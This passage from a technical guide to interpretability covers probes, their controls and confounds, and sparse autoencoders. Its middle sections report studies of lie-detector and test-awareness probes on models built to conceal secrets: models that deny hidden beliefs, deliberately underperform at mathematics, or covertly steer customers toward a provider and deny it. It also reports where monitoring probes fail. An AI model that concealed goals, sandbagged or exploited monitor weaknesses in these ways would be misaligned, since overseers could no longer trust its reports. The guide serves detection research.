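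A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity barely improved accuracy on grammar but greatly increased memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4, so its higher accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to identify.

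*Probing via Prompting* (2022) pointed out a weakness in selectivity after a prompt-based probe scored 74 per cent on a control task of this kind. The random labels depend only on the word, and an activation usually contains the word's identity. A high control score can therefore reflect what is in the activation as well as what the probe has memorised, although the argument for control tasks assumes that a representation cannot contain the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property, though high selectivity is not enough to show this.

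A control is more useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well using position alone. To test this, one control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by about 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used something besides position.

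### Correlated properties

Devbunova's probe at layer 24 was tested on the kinds of text used to train it, and classified 98.8 per cent of benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the chatbot messages. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite chatbot messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of these rewritten messages as evaluation, but none of a set of conversational test items. Rewriting messages in an academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect. Together, these results show that the probe had learned to recognise the layout of benchmark questions.

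The remedy is to train on data in which the two properties vary independently. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it classified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten messages, but all of the conversational test items, as evaluation. This does not quite show that the second probe detects the intended concept, because all the deployment examples, in both formats, came from one collection of chatbot messages, and the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples. The probe could have learned to recognise the topics in that collection. A stricter test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from new sources.

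Even the wording of a matched pair can determine the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Noël computed a difference-of-means direction from each contrast and scored the directions on 400 questions about testing and deployment. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and Noël could get either answer on four sizes of Qwen 2.5 by changing the contrast. The correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to 0.94.

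The directions also differed between wordings. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, so they were practically identical. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, which is an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël estimates that, with one wording, the reliability of a comparison between models is 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

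Noël also found that surface form alone separates most of the 400 questions, because the test-like ones are synthetic multiple-choice items and the others are real user requests. A direction built to contain no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Nguyen and colleagues, who had used the same questions, checked for simple shortcuts. Prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, well below their probe's 0.816. But these two baselines cover only a small part of what makes a multiple-choice item recognisable.

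Truth probes have a similar problem, because a true statement is usually also the one the user expects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated truth from what the user expects by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that only false statements followed the instruction. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on statements made under this instruction and on lies told to please the user. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published linear probes for truth, lying and deception, and found that they differed mainly in their training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a deception probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training set and below chance elsewhere. A score well below chance suggests that the probe detects a real property whose relation to lying has reversed in the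 new data.

If the correlated property is known, an encoding probe can estimate what the concept adds to it. An ordinary probe predicts a property from the activation, while an encoding probe predicts the activation from a list of properties. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, fitted such a regression on all the properties together, then removed one group at a time and refitted. Their measure is the unexplained variance, the share of the activation's variation that the prediction misses:

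UV = (squared prediction error) / (total squared variation around the mean)

If grammatical category matters only because it goes with particular words, removing it from a regression that still includes word identity should leave UV unchanged. In the text model BERT, removing grammatical properties raised UV, so the activations contain some grammatical information that the regression's measure of word identity does not supply.

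The method also puts different properties on the same scale. In a speech model called wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe raised UV more than removing speakers did, so a property that is easier to read can still account for less of the activation.

Shen and colleagues warn that the size of a property's contribution depends on how richly the researcher describes it. If the researcher described word identity poorly, the regression would attribute some of its effect to grammar. The regression is also linear and observational, so it can't show whether the model uses any of these properties.

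### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property from the activations and seeing whether the model's predictions got worse. Given a probe with weight vector w, one can remove its direction by replacing each activation x with

x − (w·x / |w|²) w

Once the probe's direction is removed, its score is the same for every text. Usually a new probe can still find the property along another direction, so researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. As a baseline, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. They measured how often BERT, whose final activations have 768 dimensions, predicted the right word. Before any removal, it did so about 94 per cent of the time.

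| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

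Probes could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but deleting that information did not harm the model. Deleting part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, far more than deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but the evidence is weaker because removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions, and the model could do little with any 30 dimensions.

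The answer also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before any deletion. Deleting the information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9 per cent, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden.

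How the researcher chooses which latents to ablate can change the size of the effect. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe and found that ablating the 16 SAE latents whose directions aligned best with it flipped 6.1 per cent of the model's answers. Because a latent affects the probe's score only when it is active, they also selected 16 latents by both alignment and activation. Ablating these flipped 17.6 per cent. Testing only the first set would have led them to underestimate how much the probe and the model have in common.

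Heidari and colleagues instead steered four models along the test-awareness direction as they wrote their answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness of being tested. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. Without steering, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers were rated 0, and the probe's score on a prompt hardly predicted the answer's rating. The correlation was no higher than 0.19 at any layer, about what random directions gave. So the direction can make a model talk about tests, but there is little evidence that it explains when models do so without steering.

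Nguyen and colleagues tried to change a model's behaviour by steering along the direction found by their test-awareness probe. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on purpose on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest that the model was in real use recovered 83 per cent. The model's behaviour evidently depended on information in the prompt about its situation. Steering may have had little effect because they used the wrong layer or strength, or because the probe reads a by-product that does not drive the behaviour.

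### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that scores no better than chance shows only that one classifier, with one training set, failed at one layer and token. The concept may be present but not linearly accessible, or it may be readable at another layer. The training set may be too small, or the labels may be wrong. Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes some as wanting the simplest probe, so that success reflects the representation, and others as wanting the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. Failure is therefore harder to interpret when the probe is simple.

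Two 2026 studies of lying show how much results can depend on the probe. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models that conceal something, such as a habit of inventing citations or a belief about the user's gender. The models mention the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers, so the researchers could confirm the belief before testing the detectors. They trained one probe on statements made under honest and dishonest instructions, and another on the model's answer to "did you lie?". They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers.

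When the underlying models were told to lie, the median balanced accuracy of the two probes was 0.85 and 0.81. On the trained models it was 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary instruction-following text, and it was wrong for these models. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell only to 0.75 for both probes, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers.

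In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) retested seven of these models, along with one of their own. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, and their most powerful probe was a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. For most of these models, the information was in the activations, and it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier probes that it was absent. Asking the models whether they had been truthful, and using the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no", worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

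Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe only appeared to fail on the mathematics model, because the model doesn't always believe that it underperforms. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. They offer a similar explanation for results on their own model, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. The probe detected 94 per cent of the denials to business customers, but only 2 per cent when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is serving a free customer.

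This explanation may be right, and the mathematics result supports it. But it reclassifies the probe's misses as correct answers, and without an independent measure of the model's belief in each context, it is hard to tell which they are. Either way, an auditor can't infer much from a low score in one role about what the model will do in another.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

Suppose a probe detects 95 per cent of the texts that contain a concept and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of those that don't. If the concept occurs in one text per 1,000, a million texts include 1,000 with the concept and 999,000 without it. The probe flags 950 of the first group and 9,990 of the second. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that really contain the concept, is

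950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven flags are false. Improving detection to 100 per cent would hardly change this. Half the flags would be correct if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.1 per cent, and nine in ten if it fell to about 0.01 per cent.

Tests of probes usually have similar numbers of positive and negative examples, which hides the problem. AUROC hides it too, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody could use in practice. It is more useful to report the detection rate at a low, fixed false-alarm rate, with the threshold set on separate data. Small errors in setting the threshold can change this rate a lot. An influential 2025 study of deception probes reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to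 73.2 per cent when they corrected it.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high when a probe checks an AI agent after every step. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents that had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for, and compared them with a separate language model that read the agents' actions. With both set to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the agent had begun its secret task. If errors were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have about a 40 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm at that rate. They also set the thresholds on the test data, and they name false positives as a likely obstacle to real use.

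One solution is to check the flagged texts again. In the example above, 9 per cent of flagged texts contain the concept, compared with 0.1 per cent of all texts. If a second classifier with the same error rates were run on only the flagged texts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 90 per cent of the texts flagged by both would contain the concept. Together, the two would detect about 90 per cent of the texts that contain the concept, instead of 95 per cent. In practice, two classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

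### Probes in deployment

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Detection is difficult because harmless security questions look much like harmful ones, and almost all traffic is harmless. The researchers therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds.

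Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, since training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. It missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent of those in very long ones, because a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 has only one nine-thousandth of the weight in the average. Taking the highest value of a moving average instead reduced the share of long attacks missed to under 2 per cent. However, the probe then flagged 14 per cent of harmless long prompts and 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security, because a long text offers many chances for one passage to score high by accident.

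Kramár and colleagues selected a nonlinear probe that passes each activation through a small network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of long attacks and 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and it flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts. They write that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. By their weighted measure, the probe's error was 2.6 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for the averaged linear probe and 2.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the same prompts. Using the probe but letting Gemini Flash classify the 8 per cent of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

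Anthropic has developed a similar system, which starts with a linear probe, to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) score each token as the model writes and average the scores over a sliding window, so that a single odd token cannot trigger an alarm. Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The researchers therefore give more weight in the training loss to the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe can score the innocent beginning as harmless.

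The probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.38 per cent for Anthropic's previous system. It also used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a language model classifier on everything. Since nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05 per cent, about a twentieth of the rate in the worked example.

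## Building or choosing a sparse autoencoder

Google and Anthropic could train probes for cyberattacks and weapons because they knew what they were looking for and could label examples. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when they don't yet know which concepts matter. They want a list of the concepts in each activation, but training an SAE minimises reconstruction error. Many of the difficulties in building or choosing an SAE come from this mismatch.

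### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation x, a vector of d numbers, into a list f of M latent strengths:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder computes each latent from a dot product with one row of W_enc, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. The vector b_enc has one number per latent, which shifts the threshold at which that latent becomes active. The encoder subtracts b_dec, a vector of length d, from the activation and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to describe how an activation differs from a typical one. The function σ sets most latents to zero, and its simplest form is ReLU. M is usually many times larger than d. W_dec is an estimate of W in the equation y = Wz, and f is an estimate of z.

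Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to minimise the average of

L = |x − x̂|² + λS(f) + αL_aux

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives this general form for most current designs. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f), weighted by λ, penalises codes that are not sparse, and L_aux, weighted by α, helps keep latents in use. Some designs leave out S because σ already limits how many latents can be active.

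We can run one pass by hand with the three concept directions that lie 120 degrees apart, using them as both encoder and decoder, with ReLU and no biases. The activation (−0.2, 0.866) contains concept 1 at strength 0.3 and concept 2 at strength 1. The encoder computes

w₁·x = −0.2, w₂·x = 0.85, w₃·x = −0.65

and ReLU leaves f = (0, 0.85, 0). The decoder returns 0.85w₂ = (−0.425, 0.736). The error is (0.225, 0.130), whose squared length is 0.0675, compared with 0.79 for the activation. So the reconstruction loses about 8.5 per cent of the squared length, which sounds respectable, but concept 1 has disappeared completely. The dictionary was perfect, too. A good reconstruction can hide a missed concept, especially a weak one that overlaps with a stronger one.

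Papers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is how much of the activations' variation the reconstruction misses. Shen and colleagues used the same measure with encoding probes. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always returning the average activation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also replace the model's activation with the reconstruction x̂ and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. This measure gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions.

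Neither score shows whether the latents match concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations made from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. A matching pursuit encoder, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution, gave the best reconstructions, but its latents matched the true concepts poorly. When the researchers made the concept directions overlap more, its reconstructions improved even though its latents matched the concepts less well. Vompa's lowest prediction loss on Qwen3-4B also came from an encoder of this kind, so that result is weak evidence that the encoder's latents were better.

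### Site, training text and width

The first choice is where in the model to take the activations. The residual stream suits questions about what the model represents at a given point, and an MLP layer's output suits questions about what that layer contributes. McDougall and colleagues found similar unexplained variance at both sites and at the attention output, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing either output. This is expected, since an error in one layer's output leaves the rest of the stream intact. Scores from different sites are therefore not comparable.

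An SAE cannot learn a latent for a concept that never occurs in its training text. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same kind of text as Gemma 3. For the chat versions of the models, they took user prompts from two public collections, had Gemma write the replies, and continued training the existing SAEs on these conversations. They also rescaled the activations at each site to a standard average size so that they could use the same training settings throughout the model.

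Width, the number of latents M, is harder to choose because nobody knows how many concepts a model stores. If the dictionary is too narrow, single latents represent mixtures of concepts that tend to occur together. In a wider dictionary, a general concept such as punctuation may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that doubled the dictionary's size. Only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented concepts missing from the smaller one.

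### How many latents should be active

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a right value for L0, the average number of active latents per token, and that most SAEs have an L0 below it. Researchers had long treated the choice of L0 as a trade-off with no right answer, because raising it improves the reconstruction but makes the description longer.

The three-direction example shows how a low L0 distorts latents. Suppose only one latent may be active, and concepts 1 and 2 often occur together at strengths 0.3 and 1. With the correct directions, the best reconstruction is 0.85w₂, which loses 8.5 per cent of the activation's squared length. If the second latent's direction rotates from (−0.5, 0.866) to (−0.225, 0.974), it aligns exactly with the activation and the loss falls to zero. Training therefore favours a latent that is mostly concept 2 and partly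 concept 1.

The same thing happened in their simulations, which had 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every concept correctly. At 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. Concepts that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might include a little "not Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent would push the model in several directions at once. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. Starting training at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 worked well, but an SAE that started at 2 never fully recovered.

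For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring sign. Latents that mix the same concepts point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the right L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

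The figure of 200 is only a rough guide for other models and widths. In one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range above 200, so the measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, which suggests no single value suits the whole dictionary. The best value may also depend on width. In the 2026 benchmark, an average of 34 concepts were present at a time, but an L0 of about 25 worked well for most of the SAEs, which had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts in total. With a higher L0, the latents missed fewer occurrences of their concepts but gave more false alarms.

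### Which latents stay active

The oldest activation rule combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, in which S(f) is the sum of the latent strengths. The penalty increases with the strength of the active latents as well as their number, so it makes their strengths too low. For example, if a single latent should have strength a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token. This fixes the number of latents exactly, but a simple token gets as many as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens instead. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with the values 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 and the other with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 3.0 and 2.0 for the first token and 0.9 and 0.2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps all three of the first token's values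 and only 0.9 for the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting the rest to zero. The penalty is usually the number of active latents. Gemma Scope 2 instead penalizes the squared difference between that number and a target. The number of active latents changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training has to use an approximate gradient.

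BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well in the 2026 benchmark. But on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers built from JumpReLU latents performed much better at a high L0 than those built from BatchTopK latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent can keep its own suitable threshold.

### Nested dictionaries

In a wide dictionary, a latent for a general concept can also fail to activate on some examples of that concept. Suppose one latent responds to female names and another only to the name "Lily". Both should be active on "Lily". But if the second latent's direction includes the female direction as well, the first can switch off without making the reconstruction worse, and L0 falls by one. Researchers call this absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, the latent for female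 words responded to "Lily", but the matching latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not, so a detector based on it would miss every "Lily".

Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. It has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first m latents each time:

L = Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|² + αL_aux

For Gemma 2 2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the "Lily" latent is number 20,000, the first three reconstructions cannot use it. Those three need the general latent to be active on "Lily", so switching it off there now increases the loss. The early latents therefore tend to learn broad concepts, and the later ones add detail.

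Bussmann and colleagues tested this with latents for the first letter of a word. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The ordinary SAE also needed an average of three latents per letter, compared with one for the Matryoshka SAE. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance rather than 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

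*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or values of L0. In the 2026 benchmark, Matryoshka latents detected the true concepts better than other latents did, with an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines precision with the share of occurrences detected, and 1 is perfect). Linear probes with labels for the most common concepts scored 0.97, and the gap is large for data in which every concept is a direction.

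### Dead and dense latents

Some faults are visible during training. Dead latents, for example, never become active, so they waste part of the dictionary. The usual remedy is the auxiliary loss. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's report on its public SAEs, gives it a weight of 1/32 and reports that almost every SAE finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. In the 2026 benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs did badly at low L0, apparently because many of their latents had died.

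Dense latents are active on a large share of tokens and rarely correspond to anything as specific as a name or a topic. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version of it eliminated all latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. In their automated tests, explanations of frequently active latents were slightly worse at predicting when the latent would be active. But a dense latent is not always a mistake, because some signals in a model are present on almost every token.

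### Massive activations

On some tokens, often the first in a text, a few dimensions of the residual stream have enormous values. These massive activations make the attention layers attend more to those tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of ten language models, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these activations distort both the usual reconstruction score and rankings of which latents matter most.

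In the middle layers of these models, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, only about a thousandth of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. An SAE for this model explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, which is the usual score, but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction, about 890 times the share it missed of the total.

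The ranking problem arises because there are many ways to rebuild one large component. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (12, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can rebuild it with a strength of 12. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 10, rebuild it equally well because their second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favor the first solution if it has latents to spare, so different training runs produce different sets of these partial latents. Setting the first latent of the pair to zero leaves (6, −8), which is far from (12, 0) in both coordinates. This error worsens the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important.

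Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. They counted two latents from different runs as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five most affected models, a researcher who studied the most important latents would mostly have been studying ones specific to a single training run. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

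To fix this, they subtract the dominant direction from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back after reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. With an existing SAE, one can instead leave out of the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more, which raised the share to 77.5–96 per cent without retraining.

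An L1 penalty also helps, because it favours the solution with a total strength of 12 over the one with 20. Adding this penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of matched top latents from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and left L0 and reconstruction almost unchanged. Dropping the first token of each text is enough for Llama 3.1 8B, where it cuts the direction's share of variance from 97 to 3 per cent, but not for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share stays at 99.7 per cent.

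The SAEs in the study were small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only 5 million tokens of text. The two Gemma 2 models had the least dominant directions, and their top latents were already reproducible without the fix. The fix changed average accuracy across four text-classification tasks by less than one percentage point. In a test of whether patching five top latents could switch a model between "is" and "are", success rose from 0 to 37.5 per cent in Pythia 1.4B but only to 2 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

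### One activation for a whole turn

An ordinary SAE produces a separate list of latents for every token. With an L0 of 128, a reply of 500 tokens has 64,000 latent activations to examine, and many of them concern spelling or grammar. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead average the residual stream over a whole turn T, meaning one message from the user or the assistant:

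x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

They then train an ordinary SAE on these averages, and each turn gets one list of about 128 latents. Details that differ from token to token largely average out, while properties of the whole message, such as its topic or tone, remain.

In one of their examples, from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the assistant wrongly replies that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's main latents for this reply concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent for wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. The researchers chose such examples by hand, but they also compared the two SAEs on 2,000 turns. A language model judged which set of latent descriptions gave a fuller account of each turn, and it rated the turn-averaged set fuller about 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives 77 per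 cent in a shorter account of the work. The judge compared the descriptions with a summary of the turn's content, form and tone, and this method favours general descriptions.

The judge picked the right turn out of ten 95 per cent of the time using ordinary latents and 74 per cent using turn-averaged ones, because ordinary latents record specific words. Averaging can also hide a brief concept, since one that appears on a single token in 500 gets only one five-hundredth of the weight. Google's averaged probe missed short attacks in long prompts for the same reason. The two kinds of SAE are not interchangeable. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE's squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activation, so returning zero would have been more accurate.

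Der and colleagues also trained a nested version in which half the latents must reconstruct the turn's average and the full set must reconstruct each token. Its error was 11.6 per cent on averages and 16.7 per cent on tokens, close to the 9.7 and 16.2 per cent of the SAEs specialised for each task.

### Using a released suite

Most researchers should first check whether someone has already trained SAEs for their model. Two recent public suites cover every layer of several open models.

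| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
| Versions | Base and chat | Base, except one chat model |
| Sites | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output | Residual stream |
| Width | About 16,000 or 256,000; up to a million at four layers | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
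| L0 | 10 or 100; also 50 and 150 at four layers | 50 or 100 |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU, with nested training | TopK |

Reproducing a whole suite of SAEs takes a lot of compute and storage. An SAE with M latents has about 2dM parameters, where d is the dimension of the activations it reads. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model has 5,120 dimensions, so an SAE for it with about 82,000 latents has 840 million parameters. Covering all 64 layers takes about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself has. According to Endigest's automatic summary of Google's announcement, Gemma Scope 2 has over a trillion parameters in total and required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Training a single SAE takes much less compute. Der and colleagues trained theirs on 1.58 million turns in an hour and a half on four H100 graphics processors.

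The L0 values in both suites are below the 200 that worked best for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The higher settings are a better place to start unless you want very short descriptions. McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on how interpretable the latents were.

Users should also prepare activations the way the SAE's trainers did. The Qwen Team removed extremely large activations before training, but its report gives no cutoff. When Delisle and Tan tested these SAEs on unfiltered text, unexplained variance was typically about 99 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall. After they removed the most extreme 0.8 per cent of activations, the two figures were almost equal. For Gemma Scope 2, the typical ratio was 2.1.

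Training a new SAE makes sense when no suite covers the model or site, when the text is unlike anything in the suite's training data, or when the question concerns whole turns. For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, continuing to train the existing SAE is usually better, as Google did for its chat models. Checking whether a latent would reappear in a second training run requires SAEs from more than one random seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds at four layers of each model, but for only one combination of width and L0.

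## Checking whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder are real

A newly trained SAE has tens of thousands of unlabelled latents. Before using one as evidence, a researcher has to work out what it responds to, then check whether it reflects something in the model or is a by-product of how the SAE was trained. There are too many latents to label by hand, so language models do most of the labelling.

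### How a latent gets its label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a labelling pipeline that several later studies use. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they marked the activating tokens in 40 short excerpts, listed the activation strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the excerpts had in common.

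A language model then scores the description by using it to make predictions about other excerpts. In detection, the model predicts which excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, the oldest of the three methods, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation costs at least five times as much as either of the other two. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions for a million latents costs about $200 and scoring them by detection costs about $5,900.

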